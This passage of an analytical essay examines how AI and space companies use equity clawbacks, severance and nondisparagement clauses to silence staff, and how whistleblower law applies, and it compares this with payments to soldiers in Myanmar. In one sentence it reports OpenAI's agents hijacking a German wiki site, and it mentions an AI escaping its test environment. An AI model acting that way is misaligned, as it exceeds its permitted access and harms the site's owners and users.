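SpaceX also reportedly offered departing employees severance pay in exchange for silence. The former employee who described the company's control said it tried to get a nondisparagement agreement from them "either with a carrot, or a stick if they have one". In March 2024 the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labor law, filed a complaint alleging that SpaceX made severance pay conditional on confidentiality and nondisparagement terms, according to *Elon Musk made SpaceX workers sign illegal severance agreements, NLRB says* (Morris,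 2024). On this account, SpaceX offered a similar exchange to Anthropic's, but it also held powers over vested shares that Anthropic says it never used. An employee deciding whether to accept the severance would have had to consider those powers as well.

### What a stock market listing changes

SpaceX went public in June 2026. Shareholders in a listed company can sell through a broker, so SpaceX can no longer punish former employees by excluding them from the share sales it organizes.

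The change is gradual, because a lock-up usually keeps insiders from selling for 180 days. According to Lise Buyer, who advises companies on listings, investors want a lock-up because it makes the people who know the company best hold their shares through at least one earnings report (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX sold only 4% to 5% of its stock in the offering and put the rest under an unusually complicated schedule. Insiders could sell up to 20% of their eligible shares after the first quarterly results, and more in stages (Quartz, 2026). BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported that any remaining shares would become free at six months, but The New York Times' *SpaceX’s bumpy ride on the stock market may get bumpier* later described the releases as running over ten months. Musk has to wait until June 2027 to sell most of his shares.

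A lock-up with dates fixed in advance delays sales for critics and loyal employees alike, so it is a poor tool for securing silence. How the end of the lock-up affects the employer's other powers depends on the price at which the company can take shares back.

| The company's power | While the shares are private | Once they trade and the lock-up has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Bar someone from share sales | They may wait years for cash | No effect, since they can sell through a broker |
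| Buy back vested shares at the market price | They lose any future growth | They can buy the same shares again, less tax |
| Buy back vested shares for $0 | They lose everything | They lose whatever they have not yet sold |
| Cancel unvested equity on dismissal | They lose it | They lose it |
| Pay severance for silence | They can refuse | They can refuse |

A listing does not end SpaceX's power to pay $0 after a dismissal for cause, because a company can keep such a term in its stock plan or in individual awards whether or not its shares trade. The 2024 documents are only a rough guide to what binds staff now, because the plan under which employees received their shares was due to end in 2025. After a listing, though, employees can sell vested shares as soon as the lock-up allows, which leaves the company nothing to take back unless a contract also lets it reclaim the money.

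Selling shares also removes the concentration of wealth that made OpenAI's threat so frightening. Unvested equity still gives a company leverage over current staff, who can see its value every day after a listing. A listing therefore weakens the company's hold on former staff, who have no unvested equity left, much more than its hold on current staff.

Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026) reported that SpaceX moved a vesting date from May to April, before its listing, which was expected to ease employees' worries about how much stock they could sell.

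SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reserved up to 5% of the shares on offer for "certain employees and persons identified by our executive officers", at the offering price. Fortune (2026) valued these shares at $3.75 billion, at $135 each, and noted that recipients could sell at any time because there was no lock-up. If the price had risen 20% on the first day, the recipients could have made $750 million. This is a weaker instrument than a clawback, because employees who were left out lost nothing they already had. But it gave executives a new reward to hand out based on their opinion of a person, unlike the fixed schedule for everyone else's shares.

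### xAI's staff after the merger

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Much less is known about xAI's exit documents than about SpaceX's, and it is unclear whether SpaceX's buy-back terms came to cover the shares that xAI employees held after the merger. Many of those employees left.

By 11 February, half of xAI's founding team had left, for reasons that Fortune (2026) described as unclear. One founder had left for health reasons and another to start an investment firm. According to Stocktwits' *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit*, which relays reporting by The Information, more than 50 researchers and engineers left after the takeover, and all 11 original co-founders had also gone. That count includes layoffs and dismissals as well as resignations, so it does not show how many people chose to leave.

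Those who resigned left as the largest stock market listing in history approached, and they would normally have forfeited their unvested equity. If large stakes reliably retained staff, keeping them should have been easy at that point. AI Directory summarises some of the explanations in The Information's report, including intense workloads and unrealistic deadlines. It also mentions that SpaceX's share sales let employees cash in some of their stock before the listing, so some may have left because they could afford to. Rivals were also hiring. At least 11 people went to Meta and seven to Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief. A competing offer can replace the equity a person gives up, so a large unvested grant does much less to retain people whom every developer wants to hire.

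### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says the company dismissed him for raising safety concerns. He joined in April 2024, when xAI had about thirty employees, and later supervised a team under co-founder Jimmy Ba. He sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned listing.

Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) gives Kim's account. From December 2024 he repeatedly complained that xAI gave too little attention to safety, and warned that its chatbot, Grok, could help people make biological weapons. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and Kim moved to the safety team full-time. He wrote a report on racial discrimination in the model and sent it to the legal department in August. He briefed Musk on Friday 12 September and planned to present the work to the company's leaders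 the following week. On Monday, Ba told him that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him.

The timing fits retaliation, but Kim's own account also suggests another motive. At the Friday meeting, Musk reportedly told Kim that Ba could not name any of the standards xAI used to evaluate its models. Ba may have resented an employee who had direct access to Musk and was making him look uninformed, whatever the employee was working on. The complaint also relies on Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, who reportedly objected during the dismissal meeting and said afterwards that Ba kept changing his reasons. His testimony would carry weight because he was involved at the time. However, he is not a neutral witness, because he directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president shortly before the suit.

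Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight make one allegation about equity, that xAI dismissed him "in part to prevent the vesting of his equity compensation". They offer no evidence for this beyond the dismissal itself, and it is the weakest part of their account of the company's motives, since Ba would have had little to gain personally. The loss could still be large, because on a typical four-year schedule an employee who leaves after 17 months has earned about 35% of the initial grant and forfeits the rest. Complaining at xAI therefore carried a considerable financial risk even without an unusual clause.

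Kim seems not to have accepted money for his silence, since a severance agreement would normally have included a general release barring most of these claims. He does not blame Musk. According to the complaint, Musk wanted proper safety testing and Ba refused to carry it out. On the night of his dismissal, Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back and received no reply.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to questions about the suit, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026), and no fuller answer from either company has become public. Kim's version is therefore the only detailed one, and no court has tested it.

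## What the law lets a company take back or silence

No court is known to have ruled on OpenAI's exit terms, so whether they would have held up depends on the wording of the documents, on statutes, and on rulings about other companies. OpenAI's powers over its staff's equity varied widely in legal strength, and the threat that alarmed people most, to cancel the vested units of departing staff who refused to sign, was probably among the weakest.

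### Was there a contract?

Under the release in OpenAI (2024), employees who resigned got nothing for signing except the units they had already vested. They gave up every claim against OpenAI, which gave up none against them.

In ordinary contract law, a promise to hand over something you already owe is not consideration, the exchange of value that makes a contract binding. An employee who promises silence in exchange for last month's salary is therefore not bound by that promise. If the vested units already belonged to the employees who held them, the nondisparagement clause was not binding for the same reason.

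OpenAI could reasonably answer that, because of the sixty-day clause, staff had never owned their units unconditionally, so those who signed were meeting a condition and kept units they would otherwise have lost. That argument supports the waiver of legal claims, but it supports the nondisparagement clause only if the condition required one.

OpenAI's agreement for the holding company described the condition as a "general release of claims" covering matters up to the person's departure. Such a release concerns past events, while OpenAI's nondisparagement clause governed future speech. Companies often put both in one document, but lawyers treat them as separate terms. On this reading, an employee who signed only a release had met the condition, and OpenAI gave nothing in return for silence.

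The wording most favorable to OpenAI required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". Read broadly, this would have let OpenAI put anything into the release, including a demand for half the units back. A court would probably have resisted that reading. Delaware law implies a duty of good faith in every agreement of this kind, which the parties cannot remove. The agreement also barred OpenAI from using the release to reduce a person's rights over "actions or omissions" that occurred after they left. That limit was probably meant to preserve claims over later wrongs by the company, but it confirms that the release concerned past events.

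An employee could have tested the point by signing a waiver that contained no promise not to criticise the company and delivering it within the 60 days. OpenAI would then have had to argue that, without that promise, the waiver did not count as a general release. Nobody is known to have tried this.

OpenAI might have fixed the problem by giving departing employees a few hundred dollars or a promise in return, because courts seldom ask whether an exchange was fair, only whether each side gave something. People with mutual nondisparagement agreements had received such a promise, so their agreements were probably the most enforceable. OpenAI excluded them when it released other former employees in May 2024.

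Other terms made the release hard to challenge. Signers declared that they were not under duress and had not relied on anything OpenAI's agents had told them outside the document, which would have complicated any complaint about the emails warning that their equity was at risk. If a court struck out one clause, the others survived, so OpenAI risked little by including a clause that a court might reject. Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco. Each side paid half the arbitration costs, and the loser paid the winner's legal fees unless the law forbade it. A former employee with most of their wealth in units they could not sell would have found that risk much harder to bear than OpenAI would. Even if the employee won, there would have been no public ruling for former colleagues to rely on.

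### Forfeiture in Delaware and California

California law governed the release, but the holding company that issued the units was a Delaware company, and Delaware law ordinarily governs such a company's dealings with its members. The two states treat forfeiture very differently.

Delaware's leading case is Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie, which the state's Supreme Court decided on 29 January 2024. Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm, had a partnership agreement that let it withhold money from former partners who competed with it. A lower court found the term unreasonable and refused to enforce it, but the Supreme Court reversed. As the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2025) explained, the judges reasoned that a forfeiture term does not forbid competition, so courts should enforce it like any other contract term. The exceptions, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Free to Forfeit*, are unconscionability,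 bad faith and other extraordinary circumstances.

In December 2024 the court applied the same rule to ordinary companies in LKQ v. Rutledge. Potter Anderson's *LKQ Corporation v. Rutledge* describes the dispute, in which a car parts company had granted an employee restricted stock units on terms that barred him from competing after he left. Littler (2024), an employment law firm, noted that a demand to repay vested benefits gets no stricter review than the forfeiture of unvested ones. Brennecke, a Delaware lawyer, pointed out that the judges allowed that a clawback might be extreme enough in its length and hardship to need closer review. A lifelong restriction that puts 85% of a family's wealth at risk would be a good candidate for that review.

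This deference has other limits. Mayer Brown (2025) ties it to the "employee choice doctrine", under which courts skip the reasonableness test if the employee left voluntarily, so it would have helped OpenAI less against someone the company had dismissed. It also covers only the loss of a benefit. Schwartz, Jeffers and Fraley (2024), in *Forfeiture-for-Competition Provisions in Delaware Partnership Agreements*, point out that courts still review a ban on competing for reasonableness if the company can enforce it by injunction or damages. OpenAI's release allowed the company to seek both, and to recover the units and its legal fees.

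Both cases concerned people who competed, but extending them to people who criticise is probably a small step. Courts became suspicious of noncompete terms because these restrict trade and stop people earning a living. They have no such history with nondisparagement clauses, which they routinely enforce. If a company can make vested stock conditional on not joining a rival, it can probably also make the stock conditional on not attacking the company's reputation.

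The more important difference is that the agreements in Cantor Fitzgerald and LKQ named the conduct that would cost people their money. Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, stressed that the court held the partners to a bargain that had benefited them while they were partners. OpenAI's staff had agreed to give up legal claims, but the holding company's agreement did not make their units depend on avoiding criticism. A judge who holds people strictly to their contracts would have held OpenAI to the terms of that agreement too.

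That text much more clearly supported OpenAI's powers to exclude people from tender offers and to redeem their units. It also let the company remove a member and cancel their units if it decided in good faith that their continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. This could explain legally why OpenAI changed its threat when an employee hired a lawyer. Cancelling his units over the nondisparagement clause would have required a strained reading of "general release", but the agreement already let the company exclude him from share sales.

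California protects earned pay more strongly. Its Labor Code bars employers from taking back wages they have paid and from making employees release a wage claim before receiving the wages due. If vested units counted as wages, the sixty-day clause was probably unenforceable against employees in California.

Courts have not settled to what extent equity counts as wages. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) cites Shah v. Skillz, in which a California court held that stock options are not wages. Vested profit units look more like a bonus already earned, because their holder has nothing left to pay or do, while an option holder still has to pay for the shares. But unlike a wage, the units were a claim on profits that might never exist. In Schachter v. Citigroup (2009), California's Supreme Court allowed a bank to withhold restricted stock from an employee who resigned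 before it vested, because he had not earned it. That reasoning helps people whose units have vested, unless a court treats signing the release as another condition for earning them.

Which state's law applied might therefore have decided a case. Since 2017, California has let employees who live and work there void contract terms that impose another state's law as a condition of employment, unless their own lawyer negotiated those terms. An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco could have used this rule, but OpenAI would have replied that accepting equity was not a condition of working there.

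### What an employer can buy

An employer that pays new money for silence, as Anthropic did with its severance agreements, provides the consideration a contract requires. California and federal law still limit what the agreement can bar a departing employee from saying.

California's SB 331, in force since January 2022, bars employers from using separation agreements to stop departing staff from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and anything else they reasonably believe to be illegal. If a nondisparagement clause restricts what staff may disclose about workplace conditions, the agreement must state that they may still disclose such acts. The employer must also tell them that they may consult a lawyer and give them a reasonable time to do so, at least five business days.

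OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have met the minimum of five working days, but not when a public holiday fell within it. Someone who received the papers on Friday 24 May 2024, just before Memorial Day, would have had only four. Five days is also only a minimum, and a week was arguably not a reasonable time to review a contract that controlled most of a person's wealth. OpenAI could reply that, according to the release, it had advised the employee to consult a lawyer.

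The wording was a bigger problem for OpenAI. Its release let people disclose sexual harassment or abuse and exercise rights that federal labour law does not let them waive, but it omitted the sentence SB 331 required. A court would probably have refused to enforce the nondisparagement clause against someone who reported illegal conduct at work, but that would not have helped a researcher who thought a model was dangerous but knew of no broken law.

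Under federal law, an employee aged 40 or over who gives up age discrimination claims in an individual exit agreement must have 21 days to consider it and seven more to change their mind. OpenAI's release covered those claims, but the offer expired after seven days. That part of the release was therefore probably invalid for employees aged 40 or over, though the rest could still have bound them.

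In McLaren Macomb, a February 2023 decision, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks the law by offering an agreement that makes employees broadly give up their labour rights, even if nobody signs it. The case involved a Michigan hospital that had offered severance pay to 11 workers it was laying off, under agreements that barred them from disparaging the hospital or disclosing the terms. A federal appeals court upheld the result in September 2024 on narrower grounds, without endorsing the board's new rule. In February 2025, the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on applying the decision. This made new cases based on the decision less likely but did not overturn it, since only the board or a court can do that.

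Even at its strongest, McLaren Macomb would have given AI researchers limited protection. It does not cover supervisors and managers, who often know the most. It protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, which usually doesn't include warning that a model could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI's release already exempted rights under federal labour law "to the extent that such rights cannot be waived", but a reader without a lawyer could hardly have interpreted that wording.

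Employers have a respectable reason for wanting silence when they settle a dispute. A company that pays a former employee to drop a claim wants the dispute to end, and will pay less, or refuse to settle, if the person can continue it in the press. The employee benefits too, because they can be paid for their silence. Banning promises of silence altogether would probably lead to smaller settlements and more lawsuits.

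The argument works best where there was a dispute to settle, and SB 331 reflects this by exempting negotiated settlements of discrimination or harassment claims that an employee has already brought. OpenAI used its standard release for people who had resigned voluntarily and in most cases presumably had no claim. The argument also leaves out people outside the agreement, who lose a warning and get none of the money.

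### The complaint to the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates companies that raise money from investors, including private ones. Its Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, bars anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the agency, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement, although it did not find that the statement had stopped anyone from reporting. The agency later fined J.P. Morgan's securities business $18 million over agreements with its clients.

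A threat that silences a former employee leaves no record, but the wording of the contract can itself break the rule, so investigators do not need to find someone who kept quiet out of fear.

Whistleblowers filed formal complaints about OpenAI in June 2024 and wrote to the SEC's chairman on 1 July. They objected to four features of the company's agreements: nondisparagement clauses with no exception for the SEC, a requirement to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, secrecy about the agreements themselves, and a waiver of whistleblower rewards. The SEC can pay informants a share of the penalties it collects, and it considers employers who make staff waive this money to be impeding whistleblowers. According to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, the whistleblowers' lawyers also relied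 on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and on the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to officials when reporting a suspected crime.

The exit release supports only part of this complaint. It stated that nothing in it stopped the employee from giving information to any state or federal agency, which would cover the SEC without naming it. But it made signers give up any money they might recover if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. OpenAI could argue that an SEC reward is not such a recovery, though a signer might easily have thought it was. The release also told signers to notify the company's human resources department promptly if an agency or court ordered them to disclose something. The complaint also covered employment and severance agreements, so the whistleblowers may have had stronger evidence in those.

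Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, told reporters that the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. In his August letter, Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI to say by 15 August how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023 and how many employees had sought its permission to talk to federal authorities. No penalty or settlement over the agreements has become public. The SEC may have decided that the May 2024 changes were enough, although it penalized KBR despite the company's promise to correct its wording.

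Even a successful complaint would have protected only reports to the SEC on matters that concerned investors, such as a claim that OpenAI had misled them about safety testing. Rule 21F-17 does not cover employees who tell the public, or who report a danger that has nothing to do with investors.

### Who can warn whom

Unlike limits on contracts, whistleblower laws protect a person who has spoken from dismissal or other retaliation. The protection depends on who spoke, to whom and about what, and each law sets its own conditions.

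| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Suspected breaches of law | Government, or someone at the company with authority to act |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with authority to act |
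| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first of these laws written for AI developers. It requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reports, but its protection against retaliation covers only employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. An engineer on another team who noticed a suspicious change to the training code would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which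 would protect them only if they suspected that someone had broken a law.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that SB 53 also protects warnings about danger only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government. That warning seems unlikely to have met the threshold, though the employee might have been protected if they could also point to a breach of SB 53's rules.

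US Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. It would protect people who reasonably believe there is a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Federal employees have long had a similar protection, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. The bill would also stop employers from using contracts to waive these rights or forcing disputes about them into arbitration. It would give the OpenAI employee who foresaw the break-in a much better case.

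The bill has several weaknesses, most of which Gitau and colleagues identify while supporting it. It protects someone who reports a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. It covers a developer's staff and contractors but not, they argue, people at outside groups that test models under an unpaid partnership. It would stop a company from enforcing a nondisclosure clause against a whistleblower who has already come forward, but it would not ban clauses that deter people from coming forward. Gitau and colleagues propose copying Rule 21F-17 to close that gap.

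They also want the bill to mention equity. An employee who wins a retaliation case would receive double back pay, but courts disagree about whether that includes unvested stock. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, around half of it in equity. Suppose an engineer on that pay loses a year of work, and the shares due to vest that year have quadrupled in value since the grant. The engineer has lost about $280,000 in salary and $1.1 million in stock. Doubling the salary alone would replace about 40% of the loss. Unless the law covers equity, the people with the largest unvested grants, often the most senior, have the least adequate protection.

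Whistleblowers must also prove why the company acted. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Under the federal bill, someone in her position would only need to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to presume retaliation, as a California law does, if the employer acts within 90 days of the report.

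Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally has to pass. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The amendment becomes law only if the Senate adopts it and negotiators keep it in the final text, and neither step has been announced. The U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, has its own section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

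### The press and private safety groups

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who goes to a journalist or a private safety group. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote about OpenAI's 2026 dismissals that he knew of no law protecting such disclosures and thought there probably should not be one.

The main argument for that position is that officials can investigate a claim before anyone publishes it and usually have legal duties to protect confidential information, which journalists and nonprofits generally lack. A trade secret loses its legal protection once it is public, and a detailed account of how an AI system escaped its test environment might help someone repeat the attack. If the law protected disclosure to any group that called itself a safety organisation, a company could also struggle to discipline an employee who gave its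 designs to a friend at one.

This argument justifies confidentiality agreements much better than it justifies nondisparagement clauses. OpenAI's release contained a separate promise to protect confidential information and kept in force the one staff had signed when they joined. The nondisparagement clause mainly added protection against people who kept both promises but harmed the company's reputation by giving their opinions.

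Official channels do not always bring problems to light either. Nolan reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site and that the company reportedly knew for months, but the public found out only when independent researchers revealed it. AI companies have also begun to give private evaluators some of an inspector's work. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would let outside groups such as METR verify its safety practices. Staff who help these evaluators depend on the company's permission, and the three dismissals at OpenAI show that employees and the company can later disagree about how far that permission extended.

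Gitau and colleagues suggest a compromise amendment that would protect a public disclosure if the person had already reported the problem and nobody had acted within a reasonable time, or if they reasonably believed that there was an imminent and serious danger or that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation. It would not cover classified information. European Union law already gives whistleblowers a similar route to the public in the areas it covers. An employee would still have to judge alone whether the danger was imminent enough, and might wait years for a court to decide whether that belief was reasonable, so someone with millions of dollars in unvested stock might well stay silent.

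## Armies paid through businesses: Myanmar and Egypt

American employees can ask a court whether a company may take back pay they have already earned, but soldiers in Myanmar and Egypt have no comparable protection. Their commanders control part of their income through businesses and well-paid posts. Such payments are one part of coup-proofing, and events in both countries have tested them. Myanmar's army has been fighting a civil war since it seized power in February 2021. Egypt's army let President Hosni Mubarak fall during the mass protests of 2011, and two years later it removed his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi.

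### Shares that soldiers had to buy

Myanmar's military regime founded the conglomerate Myanma Economic Holdings Limited (MEHL) in 1990, and officers still run it. It has interests in mining, beer, tobacco, banking and clothing, often with foreign partners. Outsiders knew little about its owners until January 2020, when Myanmar's company registry published a filing in which MEHL reported 381,636 individual shareholders, all serving or retired military personnel. Another 1,803 shareholders were military units and veterans' associations, which owned about a third of the shares. Amnesty International's *Military Ltd* (2020) compared this filing with a confidential shareholder report for 2010–11, which the activist group Justice For Myanmar had obtained.

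Between 1990 and 2011, MEHL paid almost 108 billion kyat in dividends, of which 95 billion (88%) went to military units. Amnesty International valued the total at about $18 billion using the official exchange rate of six kyat to the dollar, but acknowledged that the unofficial rate was very different. At the June 2020 exchange rate, the dividends would be worth about $78 million. The kyat was worth more in earlier years, so the true total was probably higher, but it was still far below $18 billion.

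A unit's dividends give its commander money to spend, and outsiders cannot tell how it is spent. Individual soldiers have no claim on that money, so only shares they own personally could work as a bond on their conduct. MEHL's "patron group", chaired by the commander-in-chief and his deputy, approved limits on how many shares a soldier could own, which rose with each promotion. In Western Command, which covers Rakhine State, 255 officers owned an average of 416 shares each in 2010–11, and 2,383 lower-ranking soldiers owned an average of 36.

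Justice For Myanmar's *How business finances the crimes of the Myanmar military* (2020) reports that MEHL had always sold its shares at 1,000 kyat each. In 2010–11, several battalions received 300 kyat a share, a 30% return in one year. So did Min Aung Hlaing, who owned 5,000 shares at the time and later led the 2021 coup. His future deputy, Soe Win, owned twice as many and received a third as much, and MEHL did not explain how it calculated dividends. At 300 kyat a share, the average officer in Western Command would have received only about 125,000 kyat that year and the average lower-ranking soldier about 11,000, or roughly $90 and $8 at the 2020 exchange rate.

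Soldiers' shareholdings seem to have grown later. In Myanmar Now's *No sign of annual payout from Myanmar military conglomerate to soldiers*, Kyaw Zaya, a retired lieutenant colonel and former MEHL director, said that soldiers had to buy shares and that the army took the money from their salaries. By his account, the lowest ranks had to invest 1.5 million kyat, and lieutenant colonels and above at least 5 million. He and Htet Myat, a captain who had defected, estimated that low-ranking soldiers received between 600,000 and 1 million kyat a year in return, or 40% to 67% of a 1.5 million kyat investment. Soldiers would have struggled to find such a return elsewhere at similar risk.

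Myanmar's soldiers paid something like Becker and Stigler's entrance fee out of their wages, and their commanders decided who received the returns. A serving warrant officer told Radio Free Asia (*In the Myanmar military, life insurance for soldiers isn’t paying out*, 2025) that he could not afford the 1.5 million kyat at once and paid 10,000 kyat a month, a rate at which the full amount would take twelve and a half years.

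These accounts are hard to reconcile with the military's own figures. The Irrawaddy reported a major general's statement that MEHL's shares were worth a total of 161 billion kyat in March 2017. If individuals owned two-thirds of them, as MEHL reported two years later, the average personal stake was about 280,000 kyat, less than a fifth of the minimum Kyaw Zaya described. Many holders may have been retired soldiers who bought under easier rules, or recruits still paying by instalments. MEHL may also have issued more shares after 2017. The minimums are therefore better evidence of what the army demanded from serving soldiers than of what a typical holder owned.

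### Who lost their dividends

The 2010–11 report lists 35 people who were no longer eligible for dividends, for reasons including desertion, imprisonment, dismissal from the armed forces and absence without leave. One of them was Aung Lin Htut, a military intelligence officer who defected and claimed asylum in the United States in 2005. It is unclear whether the people listed got back the money they had paid for their shares.

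Any army stops paying a deserter's salary, but dividends also give commanders a hold over retired soldiers, who keep their shares and no longer have a salary to lose. Kyaw Zaya said that retired officers relied on the money too. In that respect the shares resemble vested equity at a company that can still cancel it. However, the known triggers for losing dividends were military offences, and there is no public case of MEHL cutting off a retired officer only for criticising the army.

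The table lists few penalties. Radio Free Asia's *Security personnel defectors face hardship in Myanmar’s remote border regions* quotes a former major who wrote that as many as 1,000 soldiers deserted every year even before the coup. Most of them may have had no dividends to cut off, because MEHL had only 48,203 individual shareholders in 2011, about an eighth of the later number. The table may also be incomplete. In either case, the low number of penalties is weak evidence about deterrence, as it was at OpenAI.

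### When loyal soldiers stopped receiving the money

After the coup, people in Myanmar boycotted the military's businesses. Sales of Myanmar Beer, which MEHL produced with the Japanese brewer Kirin, fell 46%, and Kirin withdrew. The 2021 dividend was due that September, and soldiers were still waiting for it about six months later. An MEHL manager told Myanmar Now that reports of a delay were "just a hoax". According to a later Myanmar Now headline, the junta acknowledged that the payouts were missing. Defectors and serving soldiers told Radio Free Asia that dividends became sporadic after the coup and stopped in 2023.

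It is not known where the money went. The opposition's finance minister guessed that the generals had spent it on weapons, and an air force captain who had defected thought the army was broke. Both oppose the junta, which has not released up-to-date information on the company.

Soldiers had similar trouble with their life insurance, which they had to buy from a company run by Min Aung Hlaing's son. One captain's payslip from August 2020 shows a deduction of 25,000 kyat. He cashed in one policy when it matured in 2017 and lost the next when he defected. Soldiers who stayed could not be sure of a payment either. A university thesis that the company supported found that claims in 2018–19 came to less than 7% of premiums. Some of that gap is normal for a young insurer whose policies have not yet matured, but several families told Radio Free Asia that they had received nothing after a death. The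 company says it pays within days.

In 2017 a military plane crash killed 122 people. The insurer refused to pay the full sum for one captain on board because he had paid only 30% of his premiums. A colleague posted the rejection letter online, and the army reportedly sent the colleague to the front line. The army could punish him without a nondisparagement agreement because it decides where soldiers serve. Fear of such punishment may explain why so few people objected when the dividends stopped. Nay Myo Thit, a captain who defected, told Myanmar Now that even battalion commanders did not dare raise the matter.

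By 2023, much of what a soldier would lose by defecting had already lost its value.

| What a defector gave up | What soldiers who stayed could expect |
|---|---|
| Salary | About 300,000 kyat ($170) a month for a captain, which inflation had eroded |
| MEHL dividends | Late payments after the coup, and none from 2023 |
| Life insurance | Disputed: families describe unpaid claims, and the insurer denies delay |
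| Death benefits and pension for the family | Uncertain: Frontier Myanmar's *‘It was all lies’* reports that the junta was refusing them to widows |

V, the value at risk in the inequality for silence, had fallen sharply for these items. Defections mostly fell as the payments dried up, but they should have risen if money had been the main thing keeping soldiers in the army. According to Frontier Myanmar, the defectors' organisation People's Embrace had counted roughly 10,000 defections by late 2022, about 8,000 of them in 2021, when the dividend was only a few months late.

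### How many left anyway

New Mandala's *Defection and revolution in Myanmar* reports that around 4,000 soldiers and 10,000 police officers had registered as defectors with the opposition government by 2024. The opposition benefits from high numbers, but it registers only people who denounce military rule, so its count leaves out a larger, unverified number who deserted without doing so. If the army had about 130,000 members, as Radio Free Asia assumed for another calculation, about 3% of its soldiers registered as defectors in three years. Those 4,000 soldiers are only slightly more than the 3,000 who would have deserted in that time at the highest rate reported before the coup, though most earlier deserters did not join an opposition.

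Two and a half times as many police as soldiers registered. This gap would be expected if shares in MEHL kept soldiers in place, since its individual shareholders are military personnel and police officers presumably had no shares to lose. Other differences could explain the gap equally well. Protesters invited the police at the barricades to join them, and the first officers crossed over on 9 February 2021, eight days after the coup. The public saw soldiers as the perpetrators of the violence, and soldiers feared that nobody would welcome them.

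Leaving was also so dangerous that any dividend would have mattered little by comparison. The military issued death sentences against defectors in hiding and spread messages suggesting that resistance forces killed soldiers who came over to them. Whole families are part of military life, so a soldier had to bring relatives to safety or cut ties with them. According to Mizzima, pro-military supporters tracked down and harassed one defector's sister who lived in Dubai.

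The opposition tried to improve soldiers' outside options. From August 2021 it promised defectors security, material support and positions in a future federal army. It paid monthly allowances, and from April 2022 it gave cash to those who brought equipment with them. Defections were frequent from that August until mid-2022, then slowed, partly because the military tightened its controls and partly because the support fell short of what defectors had hoped for. One defector's wife told Radio Free Asia that her family, with many children, was living on 200,000 kyat a month, two-thirds of a captain's salary. Defectors' hopes of asylum in other countries also went largely unmet.

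Defections by frontline soldiers rose again in 2023, the year the dividends stopped. New Mandala attributes this to the resistance's advances and soldiers' fear of dying in battle, and contrasts these later defectors with the early ones, who mostly refused to take part in violence against civilians. More than 6,000 soldiers, including entire battalions, surrendered in about six months around the turn of 2024, but surrender to a stronger enemy is weak evidence about loyalty. The first large group to change sides together was an allied militia in Kayah State, whereas regular soldiers had defected one at a time.

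Myanmar's army therefore survived the test even though it did not pay its soldiers what it owed them. Fear and the lack of a safe alternative explain this better than the shares do. Since 2024 the army has also relied on conscription. Frontier Myanmar's *‘I’m supposed to go home’* reports that early conscripts who had finished their two years could not get discharge papers and that their pay was dwindling.

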